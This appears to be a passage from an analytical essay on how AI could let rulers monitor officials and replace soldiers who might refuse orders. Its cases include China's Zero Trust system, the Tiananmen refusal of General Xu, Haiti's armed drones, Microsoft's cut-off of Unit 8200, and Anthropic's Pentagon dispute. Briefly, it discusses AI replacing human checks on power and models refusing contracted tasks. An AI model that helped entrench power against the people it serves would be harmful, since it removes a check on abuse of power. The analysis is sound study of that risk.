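China has tried using AI to monitor its own officials. Chen (2019), in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off for being too efficient?*, a report for the South China Morning Post, described Zero Trust, a system built by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal control bodies. It could search more than 150 protected central and local government databases, and used them to map officials' social relationships. It looked for signs such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of an official or one of his family or friends. It then calculated the likelihood of corruption and alerted the authorities if the result passed a threshold.

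The system could compare several sets of records in case officials had falsified one. If a village had received money for a road, for example, the system could check satellite images for signs that an official had kept the money. Party discipline inspectors spent many hours labelling suspicious patterns in the data to train the system. They also had to check its results, because it could identify a suspect quickly but was bad at explaining why.

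According to Chen, Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, for offences including embezzlement, abuse of power and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Over roughly the same period, the authorities had disciplined an estimated 1.4 million party members and government employees nationwide. Zero Trust ran in 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the total, and accounted for about 0.6 per cent of the cases. The comparison is rough, because these places were poor and isolated and may have had fewer officials than average, but it does not suggest that the system caught more people than ordinary investigators did elsewhere. One researcher said the system was right in most cases, but Chen gives no count of false alarms.

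A computer scientist on the programme said that a superior could use an alert to approach an official before he made bigger mistakes. A ruler might find this more useful than an arrest, since he keeps the official's skills and the official knows that someone has a file on him.

Another researcher said the programme had stayed in remote areas to "avoid triggering large-scale resistance among bureaucrats". Even so, Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua, all in Hunan province, switched the system off. One researcher suggested they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology", and no local authority answered Chen's questions. Xiushui, a county in Jiangxi province, was still using the system, but some officials there objected that no law allowed a computer to search sensitive databases. A discipline official in the county said nobody had wanted to hand over data, although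 people usually did so under "a bit of pressure".

Corrupt officials had an obvious motive to get rid of Zero Trust, but the evidence that this is why it was shut down comes largely from people who worked on the system. Either way, the local governments it monitored could turn it off, and a more capable model would not have changed that.

The party's central discipline commission has since promoted similar tools. In January 2025 Xi called for more ways to fight corruption, and the commission stressed the use of big data. That month, investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets, after AI flagged possible misconduct in several public tenders (The Standard, *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*). The state broadcaster said he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe the committees reviewing their bids. Kam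 (2025), in *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, lists DeepSeek among the tools in use. In January 2026 the commission called for a digital inspection and supervision system, according to Yang Zekun (2026), in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*. The commission also emphasised "law-based and regulated application", which might answer the objection in Xiushui.

All these systems look for corruption rather than plots. Bribes tend to leave traces in bank accounts and property registers, but two generals can agree on a coup in person without leaving any record. Evidence of corruption can still help a ruler against plotters by giving him grounds to remove an officer he distrusts for other reasons.

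### Complaints on Weibo

Public complaints are another source of information about officials. Local politicians in China control the local press and administration, so they can hide their failings from Beijing. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, warn that a government that censors too much may come to depend for information on regional bureaucrats or the security services, who can use that dependence to advance their own agendas.

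In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) examined 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013. They estimate that about 668,000 of these discussed specific cases of corruption before the government had acted, and they found no evidence that the authorities systematically punished the people who wrote them. Most of the information concerned lower-ranking officials. More than 4 per cent of posts mentioning a county or village party secretary discussed a specific corruption case, compared with about 0.2 per cent of posts mentioning Xi.

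The researchers then compared 200 politicians whom the state later charged with corruption to 480 in similar jobs nearby whom it did not charge. Two to seven months before the charge, the charged politicians appeared in an average of 3.9 posts that also contained a word linked to corruption, compared with 0.4 for the others. They already appeared in more such posts one to two years before the charge, averaging 4.7 compared with 1.8.

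The posts would be less useful under a simple rule than these averages suggest. If Beijing had investigated every politician with at least one such post, it would have investigated 192 people, of whom it later charged 67, or 35 per cent. Among politicians picked at random from the same 680, the share would have been 29 per cent. The rule would also have missed 133 of the 200 who were later charged. A rule based on the number of posts could probably do better, and some of the other 125 politicians flagged by the simple rule may have been corrupt too.

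The posts might also predict charges because the central government, after deciding to remove a politician, stops censoring accusations against him or plants some of its own. Qin and colleagues looked for this in only one case, that of Bo Xilai, a Politburo member who was removed from office in 2012. They found that censors blocked posts mentioning him throughout the investigation, and that corruption stories had not been building up beforehand.

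A ruler who tolerates complaints online risks helping protests spread. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, found that social media had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes between 2009 and 2017, despite strict censorship. A ruler would like to read complaints about a mayor while blocking calls to protest outside the mayor's office. Karpa and colleagues argue that Chinese censors already do this, and that AI is making it cheaper.

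### The purges of Chinese generals

Weibo users can see a mayor's expensive watch, but they know much less about what generals do, so Xi has to rely on inspectors inside the army. Since mid-2023 he has carried out what The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (2026) calls China's biggest military purge in half a century.

In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. By January 2026 five of the six generals who had started the term on the commission with Xi had been purged. Two of them, Liu Zhenli and Zhang Youxia, who had been the highest-ranking officer after Xi, formally lost their seats on the state commission on 28 August (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). *China's Military Purge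 Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) dates another 33 party expulsions, of soldiers and civilians, to 29 October.

These purges could mean that monitoring works. Inspectors may have become better at finding corrupt officers, or they may have uncovered a real threat to Xi. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports accusations of disloyalty and faction-building against Zhang Youxia.

They could equally mean that monitoring fails. Xi had promoted many of these men himself. Those expelled in October included two of his former military aides, one of whom had worked for him since the 2000s, according to Head Topics' Japanese analysis *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*. If the charges are true, either the checks before their promotions missed the offences, or Xi knew and promoted them anyway.

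Or Xi may distrust his inspectors' reports and remove people whether or not the inspectors have found anything. Svolik's account of dictators who gradually overpower their allies would also predict purges of innocent people.

The investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary, is just as hard to interpret. In November 2026 he became the fourth Politburo member to face investigation since 2022, according to The Irish Times' *A bright star falls in China* (2026). In *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again*, Tatlow and Feng (2026) don't know why he is being investigated, but wonder whether Xi is removing possible challengers before the party congress in autumn 2027.

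Later events could help distinguish between these explanations. If monitoring works, officers promoted since the purge began should last longer than the men they replaced. Outsiders have so far seen little of the evidence against any of the generals, and it is unclear whether AI helped identify those generals.

Xi seems not to have escaped the trade-off between loyalty and competence, despite his surveillance. In August, acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). The one general left on the commission, Zhang Shengmin, comes from political work rather than operational command. The China scholar Steve Tsang, quoted in Boursorama's *Zhang Shengmin, le Monsieur propre de l'armée chinoise promu au Politburo*, says that Zhang stands out for political loyalty rather than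 military professionalism. Egorov and Sonin would expect a ruler who felt exposed to make this kind of appointment. The purge may also have given other officers less reason to be loyal, if they believe that some of those purged were innocent.

### Who controls the monitoring system

Zhang Shengmin was also the army's chief discipline inspector from 2017 until July 2026, and so oversaw most of the purge. In October 2026 he joined the Politburo, the first person to do so outside a party congress since 1994. UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*, which relays a Japan Times report, says he may help choose and vet new commanders.

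There is no public evidence that Zhang used the inspections against his rivals, but someone in his position could. A chief inspector can decide which files to open and what to tell the ruler, and every officer who wants promotion has a reason to please the inspector. Xi may have limited this risk by giving the inspector's job to another general, Zhang Shuguang, whom he has kept off the commission.

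AI could concentrate the same power in fewer hands. Discipline inspectors taught Zero Trust what counted as suspicious. Someone who trained a similar system to watch officers could make a friend's purchases look normal or an enemy's look criminal, and fewer people would notice if only a few worked on it. The engineers who maintained the system would have similar power over the ruler. He could copy Saddam Hussein's overlapping agencies by giving the same records to two systems with separate operators and comparing the results, but more people could then read the files.

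A government does not need frontier AI to match bank records with property deeds. It can run an open-weight model on its own computers without revealing its officials' secrets to a foreign company. A ruler might want a more capable system if it let him search the records and question the evidence himself, without relying on an inspector. He would still depend on the people who trained the system and chose which databases it could read.

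## Replacing soldiers and police who may refuse orders

A monitoring system can warn a ruler that an officer is disloyal, but it can't make the officer order his men to fire. Two events of 1989 show how much a government depends on soldiers and police who are willing to use force against a crowd, and how far it can work around those who aren't.

### Leipzig and Beijing

In June 1989 Chinese troops killed hundreds of people in Beijing, or thousands by some estimates, while crushing pro-democracy protests. East Germany's parliament publicly approved of the crackdown. When opponents of the East German government prepared to march through Leipzig on 9 October, many feared the same treatment. The authorities had assembled several thousand police, soldiers and members of the ruling party's factory militia. About 70,000 people marched, and the forces did not act against them.

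No one ordered the forces in Leipzig to shoot the marchers, so none of them had to disobey. The acting regional party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, asked the leadership in East Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and had the forces hold back. The size of the crowd probably influenced him, as did a public appeal for calm by the conductor Kurt Masur, three local party officials and others. He also had reason to doubt that militiamen would attack their neighbours. Erich Honecker resigned as East Germany's leader nine days after the march, and the Berlin Wall opened about a month after it.

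In Beijing, one general, Xu Qinxian, did refuse. He commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from the capital. A court martial tried him in secret in 1990, and a six-hour video of the trial appeared online on 25 November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). The historian Wu Renhua, one of the people who posted the video, told The New York Times that he had checked its details (*The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*, 2025). Two other historians of the protests saw no reason to doubt its authenticity.

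On 18 May 1989 Xu was in hospital with a kidney stone when his superiors called him to the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region. They told him to send about 15,000 armed troops into the city as part of a first force of 50,000. In the translated court record, Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he recalls asking what "other weapons" meant and being told heavy machine guns. He objected that the protests mainly needed a political solution, and that if the government had to use force, the police and the paramilitary Armed Police should be enough. If it insisted on using the field army, he argued, it should keep the troops in the suburbs as a deterrent. He told the court that the lines are clear in a battle, but that here "good people and bad people are mixed together".

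Another general at the meeting testified that the room went silent for about a minute. Xu said that his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him. But he accepted that the 38th Army would have to obey, and under pressure he passed the order to its political commissar by telephone, adding that he would not take part himself. The next day, after a colleague pleaded with him, he agreed to go with the army if it entered Beijing. By then the leadership had lost patience, and it cut off his contact with the army's officers and later detained him. The 38th Army went in under a new commander and became notorious for shooting bystanders as well as people who resisted. The court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

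### What refusal can stop

When Xu refused, the leadership lost a commander but still had his troops. His defence lawyer argued that Xu had declined to act but had not obstructed anyone else. The government also made it hard for doubts to spread. It gave its orders orally, and Wu thinks it may have summoned generals one at a time so that they could not share their concerns. News of Xu's refusal got out anyway. The prosecutor read out in court leaflets from Tiananmen Square that called Xu a hero of democracy, and blamed him for encouraging the protesters.

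A calculation with invented numbers shows why one refusal was not enough. Suppose a ruler needs ten units to clear his capital, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. If he has exactly ten, the chance that all of them obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If he has 15, the chance that at least ten obey is about 94 per cent, because up to five can refuse without stopping him.

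Spare units help much less when many soldiers share the same doubts. If a national crisis lowers each unit's chance of obeying to 50 per cent, the chance of finding at least ten willing units among 15 falls to about 15 per cent. Real units also watch one another, so the first refusals can lead to more. In Romania, two months after the Leipzig march, the army as a whole stopped using force, and Ceaușescu had no other armed group strong enough to save him.

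Leipzig suggests that doubts about obedience can matter before anyone refuses an order. A leader who expects his forces to disobey may never give the order, since a public refusal would show everyone how weak he is. Machines that were sure to obey would remove that fear, but a leader could still hesitate for other reasons. In East Germany, the leadership's indecision may have mattered as much as its doubts about whether its forces would obey.

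### How machines could reduce the need for consent

Using force on a large crowd normally requires thousands of people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse, delay or go home. Armed machines let each person apply more force, so fewer people have to agree. The ruler can choose those few for their loyalty instead of relying on conscripts from the whole population. These operators can also work in a building far from the crowd, where protesters can't plead with them and trusted officers can watch them.

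In *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (2016), Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann argued that drones leave a ruler with fewer soldiers to persuade, and that the people most loyal to him can supervise their use directly from central locations. They were otherwise mostly sceptical about the drones of the time, which flew low and slowly, were easy for air defences to shoot down, and could not take and hold territory. But they thought drones might matter more at home, because autocrats had often failed to repress protest when large numbers of troops would not fire on fellow citizens. They quoted Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, who predicted in 2015 that authoritarian regimes that saw people as the weak link would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

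The main weakness of drones in war is their vulnerability to air defences, which protesters don't have. But drones can't hold ground, so someone still has to occupy the square after the crowd has fled. Horowitz and colleagues also cite research showing that autocratic leaders are especially likely to seek armed drones. This finding doesn't show that these leaders distrust their soldiers, because they may want the drones for a border dispute or for prestige.

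Having fewer people to persuade does not by itself make a force more reliable. Suppose that in the earlier example machines let the ruler clear the capital with any two of three crews. If each crew has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, he succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, slightly less often than with ten units out of 15, because each refusal now removes a larger share of his force. If the chance is 50 per cent, he succeeds half the time instead of 15 per cent of the time. He gains more from being able to select the crews. If he can find three that are each 95 per cent likely to obey, he succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. He would be unlikely to find 15 whole units that reliable.

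Heather Roff went further in a 2016 post for Duck of Minerva about autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without an operator. She started from a theory of political survival in which a leader keeps office by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support he needs. Soldiers and police usually belong to it because they carry out the regime's violence. A leader who could automate repression would no longer need to reward them, and could use the same machines to frighten the rest of the coalition into supporting him. Roff imagined weapons linked to facial recognition and to systems that track people's movements and social media.

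Roff argued that machines would spare a ruler the continuing expense of buying people's loyalty. She acknowledged that she was relying on several hypotheticals and that leaders have always needed institutions staffed by people, but replied that no one has yet seen a system of repression that could work without people. She also accepted that people might eventually rise up against such a system, but thought that a leader with natural resources or foreign aid might survive.

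In *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, Feldstein (2019) considered AI systems in general, not only weapons. He thought these systems, which China was supplying to other authoritarian governments, could change the relationship between citizens and the state. Surveillance can also reduce the number of people whose obedience a ruler needs. Chinese police departments hired fewer people after buying facial recognition. If police can stop organisers before a march, the ruler may not have to find out whether his soldiers would fire on the marchers.

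*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to all states, including democracies. It argues that governments serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff the security forces. Security forces can overthrow a government that harms them or their communities too badly, or stand aside while others do, and both individuals and whole organisations can refuse particular orders. AI could weaken these limits on government by doing the work of the people who now impose them. In this account, governments would automate because machines were cheaper or because rival states were doing it, so no ruler would need to plan the change.

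The same paper compares this future with states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their taxpayers and buy the loyalty of their elites and armies. A guaranteed share of AI wealth might have a similar effect, since a ruler would not have to raise it from his own people. But he would still depend on his soldiers, and if he feared them, he might still want machines to replace them.

Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", would not build up their own power bases or defy authority on principle. That condition matters because a ruler who replaced his army with machines he couldn't control would still be in danger from his own forces.

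### Haiti's armed drones

Haiti's government has used armed drones against gangs in and around the capital, Port-au-Prince, since 1 March 2025 because its police were too weak to fight them alone. The campaign shows what happens when a government adds remotely operated weapons to a weak police force, and how many people the government still needs. It is not an example of coup-proofing, since the government was not trying to protect the prime minister from his own forces.

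The drones belong to a task force that Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé created. It works outside the normal oversight of the National Police and includes private contractors, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. One contractor is Vectus Global, owned by Erik Prince, the former owner of the military contractor Blackwater. Vectus sent nearly 200 people to Haiti under a one-year contract. The US State Department licensed the company to export defence services there.

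Little else about the task force is public. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reports that the government has not told the international community what the task force's mandate is or who belongs to it. Amnesty International's *Haiti* calls on the authorities to say who operates the drones and under what legal framework.

Human Rights Watch (2026) analysed attacks reported by organisations working in Haiti. It counted at least 1,243 people killed, about nine per operation, and 738 injured in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). The dead included at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups, and 17 children. The UN human rights office also counted 60 people outside the gangs killed over almost the same period, though its figure includes people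 shot from helicopters.

The UN's office in Haiti, BINUH, has continued the count, reporting that explosive drones killed or injured at least 69 residents, five of them children, from January to March 2026 (cited in Security Council Report, 2026). For April to June, BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) reports nine people not associated with gangs killed or injured, six of them children. Both figures include injuries, so they can't be added to the 60 deaths. The fall to nine doesn't show that the strikes have become more precise, because the number of strikes may also have changed.

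Some much larger figures for Haiti include deaths not caused by drones. The UN documented 4,595 deaths from all armed violence in the first ten months of 2026, according to Arab News' *UN urges forces in Haiti to use deadly force only as last* (2026). Many of these people were killed in ground operations or by gangs.

Human Rights Watch and the UN human rights office suspect that some of the strikes were unlawful killings. Human Rights Watch said at least some appeared to be deliberate extrajudicial executions, and described strikes in crowded districts that killed or injured dozens of people at a time. In September 2025, drones aimed at a party that gang members were attending killed four children playing in the street nearby. A drone operator may be safer than a soldier in the street, but he still has to distinguish gang members from their neighbours. Xu had warned of the same difficulty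 in 1989.

The drones have hurt the gangs without defeating them. Researchers at the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, quoted by Small Wars Journal, found that the strikes had forced gang leaders to keep moving and made it harder for them to attack in daylight. But by March 2026 the campaign had not killed or captured any major leader. Leaders fortified buildings, dug shelters and surrounded themselves with civilians. In October the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said gangs were still expanding and rearming, as Africanews' *At least 5,700 killed, wounded in Haiti gang crisis this year* (2026) reports.

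Haiti's drone operations still rely mostly on people. The drones send live video to operators who control the strikes remotely, according to CaribbeaNet Roundup. Police have also gone door to door with drone support. Storing the weapons puts people at risk too. A drone exploded by accident at a police base in August 2025 and killed two officers, according to a photo caption in Reuters' *1200 people dead as Haitian security forces ramp up targeting of gangs* (2026).

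After a year and a half of drone strikes, Haiti's government also still needs more soldiers on the ground. An international force meant to reach 5,500 had only about 1,500 people by October 2026. Later that month, El Salvador sent more than 2,000 troops to rescue four of its airmen, and the troops helped retake the national stadium from criminal groups. El Salvador said it would withdraw them after the rescue, but Haiti's government suggested that it would like them to stay.

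### The people who remain

The main objection to the substitution argument is that automation shifts human judgement to other people rather than removing it. Someone still has to choose the targets, fly or supervise the machines, repair them and update their software. An operator can refuse to fire, just as a police officer can, and a technician can ground a whole fleet. Commanders still have to turn a ruler's general order into specific instructions.

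Xu's case supports part of this objection. He refused in a conference room, before he had faced any protesters, because he had considered what the order would mean. Distance from the crowd would not have changed his mind, though it might have made a difference to his soldiers, who met people in the streets. A ruler with remote weapons would probably face less resistance from ordinary soldiers, but he would still need commanders who agreed with the order or would carry it out anyway.

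The reply is that a small group of operators is easier to choose, watch and pay than a large police force. A reader responding to Roff on Duck of Minerva suggested that riot-control robots would still need many human operators, but fewer than the police they replaced. The state could digitally record everything the operators did and house them in a few places, where a small number of armed loyalists could supervise many unarmed staff. Because the state would not need to protect officers' lives, the robots might also use less lethal force and so give the opposition fewer martyrs.

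The savings could be very large. A bonus of $1,000 for each member of the 50,000-strong force first planned for Beijing would cost $50 million. The same money would pay 200 operators $250,000 each. A small force would also be easier to recruit entirely from trusted communities. Saddam Hussein's tribe was too small to fill the lower ranks of an army division, but it could have supplied 200 drone operators.

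However, the people who remain are more powerful than the soldiers they replaced. A plotter would also have fewer people to win over, and he too could offer each of them a fortune. Quinlivan pointed out that a coup is easier to detect when it needs many units. If 200 people controlled most of the state's armed force, a plot might need only a few of them and be much harder to detect. The ruler would then face the guardianship dilemma again with a smaller group, which could include the people who wrote or maintained the software.

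A ruler could reduce this risk by dividing the machines among several rival units, as he might divide an army. Each unit would need its own operators and technicians, so he would lose some of the savings. He could also hire foreigners, who have fewer ties to the crowd. Iran's government relied partly on foreign militias in January 2026, and Haiti's government uses foreign contractors for its drones. But contractors can leave when their contracts end, and their own governments may be able to recall them.

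### From remote control to automated forces

Governments already use only some of the systems that the substitution argument describes. Haiti's drones need human operators, and facial recognition needs officers to act on its matches. These tools can reduce the number of people a ruler must rely on, but they can't replace everyone. A government also doesn't need its own frontier AI programme to get them. Haiti, one of the world's poorest countries, obtained armed drones through a contract.

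The autonomous weapons Roff describes would go further by removing the operator. A small weapon that attacks whatever matches a stored description might not need a very capable AI system. Policing a crowd is harder, because the machine would have to distinguish a rioter from someone running away and stop at the right time. A ruler who only wanted to spread terror might accept many mistakes. But a ruler might not want machines that killed his supporters or turned a small protest into an uprising by firing too soon.

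The most ambitious version would replace commanders as well. In Beijing the order passed from the party leadership to the military region, from there to Xu, and from him to the army's political commissar, and each step gave someone a chance to object. A ruler who could direct thousands of machines himself would not need to ask a general like Xu, but he would need AI that could plan an operation, interpret vague instructions and respond when the crowd did something unexpected. That would require a highly capable general-purpose system, so replacing commanders gives a ruler a stronger reason to want frontier AI than using drones or cameras does. No government is publicly known to have built such a force.

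## Buying control systems from suppliers who can refuse

A ruler can rely on AI that somebody else built, as the Chinese police bureaus that use DeepSeek's model do. For internal control, building his own makes sense only if he can't get what he wants from a supplier, or fears that the supplier will cut him off later. Two American companies have recently restricted what a government could do with their products, but most governments that wanted surveillance AI have been able to buy it.

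### Who bought surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI, chiefly facial recognition, between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries from 2008 to 2021. In one, Huawei sold Laos a "safe city" system in 2015. The researchers began with the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report, then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies it named and of others from a financial database. Software picked out possible deals and research assistants checked them. They knew the price of only about 5 per cent of the deals, and the median of those prices was a little over $20 million.

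China made the most deals, 250 compared with 215 for the United States. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57. The study also found that the average exporting country was 36 percentage points less likely to sell a given country surveillance AI than other advanced products, such as robots, while China was about 12 points more likely to. China's police contracts at home probably helped, since companies that won them became more likely to export.

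The study's finding that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI holds only in comparison with their imports of other advanced products. Mature democracies signed more deals, averaging 18.2 each against 8.5, partly because they are richer. After the study adjusted for the size of each economy and the distance between buyer and seller, autocracies and weak democracies bought surveillance AI about as often as mature democracies did, but bought other advanced products less often.

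Autocracies and weak democracies did buy more surveillance AI from China. On average, they each signed 2.2 deals with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones, while mature democracies each signed 1.6 with Chinese companies and 2.4 with American ones. None of China's other advanced exports went disproportionately to autocracies, and countries that received Chinese aid were no more likely to buy its surveillance AI. American companies' scruples don't seem to explain the pattern either. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had adopted policies against such exports, starting in 2018, and China's sales were already going disproportionately to autocracies before then.

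Governments also seem to have bought more when they faced unrest. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was about 7 percentage points more likely to sign a deal for Chinese surveillance AI. This estimate narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Allowing for each country's own trend raises it to between 9 and 10 points, right at the threshold. During unrest, mature democracies did not show this increase, and autocracies did not buy more American surveillance AI. Autocracies' imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern to their surveillance AI deals with China, which suggests that they were buying several means of coercion at once.

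The data are yearly, so a government that signed a contract in March and faced protests in October counts as having bought in a year of unrest. The measure of unrest is also broad, covering investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases kept anyone in power. One of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI in periods of high unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If the imports made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11 per cent of the time. Beraja and colleagues treat the imports as one of several things governments do when they tighten control.

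These deals show that a government could get AI for internal control without having an AI industry of its own. Countries with no domestic investment in AI were, if anything, more likely to import surveillance AI from China. But the deals predate the spread of large language models, so they show little about how governments now obtain the newest systems.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, wanted to record and analyse the phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. It concluded that it lacked the infrastructure to handle a whole population's calls, according to intelligence sources cited in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). Its commander met Microsoft's chief executive in 2021, and from 2022 the unit stored the calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The archive,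 in a data centre in the Netherlands, held as much as 8,000 terabytes. People in the unit summed up the project as "A million calls an hour", according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report republished by the Irish Examiner.

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after an internal review, the company said it believed it had kept to its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. On 6 August, The Guardian and two partner outlets revealed Unit 8200's archive of recordings. Within days, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli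 defence ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported parts of The Guardian's account, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

The Israeli military did not respond on the record. Unnamed military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had expected the decision, had backed up its data, and had suffered no harm to its operations. They might have said so even if it were untrue, but the archive does seem to have left Microsoft's servers before the company cut off access.

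Microsoft had stored the calls for about three years before it acted. It does not look at customers' content, even during an investigation, so it relied on its own accounts, documents and emails. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get. If a customer keeps his use of the cloud secret, the terms of service may therefore be unlikely to be enforced against him until somebody leaks.

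The inquiry ended on 4 June 2026, according to *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). An outside law firm had confirmed the earlier findings, and Microsoft promised closer checks before it signs contracts with security agencies. The company still sells the Israeli defence ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The summary does not mention that the head of Microsoft's Israeli office left in May after an internal investigation into the office's defence work, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out.

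Israel has become less dependent on Microsoft. By May it had moved some defence systems to Amazon and Google, and the defence ministry was expected to renew its main Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale, according to an Israeli business daily cited in JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*.

The archive covered Palestinians in the occupied territories, and there is no sign that anyone used it to protect Israel's leaders from Israeli rivals. But a ruler who stored recordings of his own citizens' calls on a foreign company's servers could lose access in the same way.

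### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was negotiating a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. It wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own and worried about the effects of AI surveillance on civil life, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon replied that a private company should not dictate how the military uses technology it has bought. A democratic government can hold that view without planning either disputed use. It may think law and elected officials should set the limits, or worry that a supplier will object in the middle of a war.

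Days before the government broke with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its technology. On 27 February 2026, President Trump instead ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries. Military contractors were also supposed to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

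Anthropic's two lawsuits over its designation as a supply chain risk have so far had opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, and wrote that the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not blacklist Anthropic. In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, in a case about a different procurement rule. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the ruling doesn't cover the rest of the federal government. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was considering further review.

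The two courts also differed on how much power a supplier keeps after delivery. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models already installed in national security systems, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. The appeals court's majority stressed that Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use this to block tasks the contract allowed. Both points can be true, because a company that can't reach a model on a customer's computers may still have trained it to refuse certain requests before delivery. Running the system on his own computers protects a ruler against being cut off by the supplier, as Unit 8200 was, but not against trained refusals he doesn't know about.

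Even with other vendors to choose from, the U.S. government evidently found Anthropic's models hard to give up, at least for fighting wars. Claude was so deeply embedded in the military's systems that the Pentagon kept using it in the bombing campaign in Iran after the February orders, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Officials also kept discussing possible sensitive uses of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

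Nothing in the public record shows that the administration wanted Claude in order to stay in power. But a ruler afraid of his own people would highly value the two uses that Anthropic ruled out.

The case also suggests that a ruler would be better off with a domestic supplier. The US government could threaten to compel an American company by law, but an independent judge in California stopped the February measures there. A dictator could make the same threat to a company in his own country, and its managers could not expect a judge to protect them. He would not need a state laboratory if he had capable private companies that could not refuse him. But few rulers have such companies, and those who depend on foreign suppliers have to look for a way around a refusal.

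### A seller who promises not to refuse

In 2021 Israel signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon, known as Project Nimbus, which was meant to prevent the kind of dispute it later had with Microsoft. According to leaked finance ministry documents described in The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink inside Israel's deal with Google, Amazon*, the companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or they change their policies, and would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties if they did. They reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted these terms. Intelligence sources said Unit 8200 later planned to move its archive to Amazon.

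The documents also describe a secret signal that a company was supposed to send if a foreign court made it hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell anyone. The company would pay Israel a sum in shekels based on the telephone code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is 1, or 3,900 for Italy, whose code is 39. If the company thought even this was forbidden, it would pay 100,000 shekels without identifying the country.

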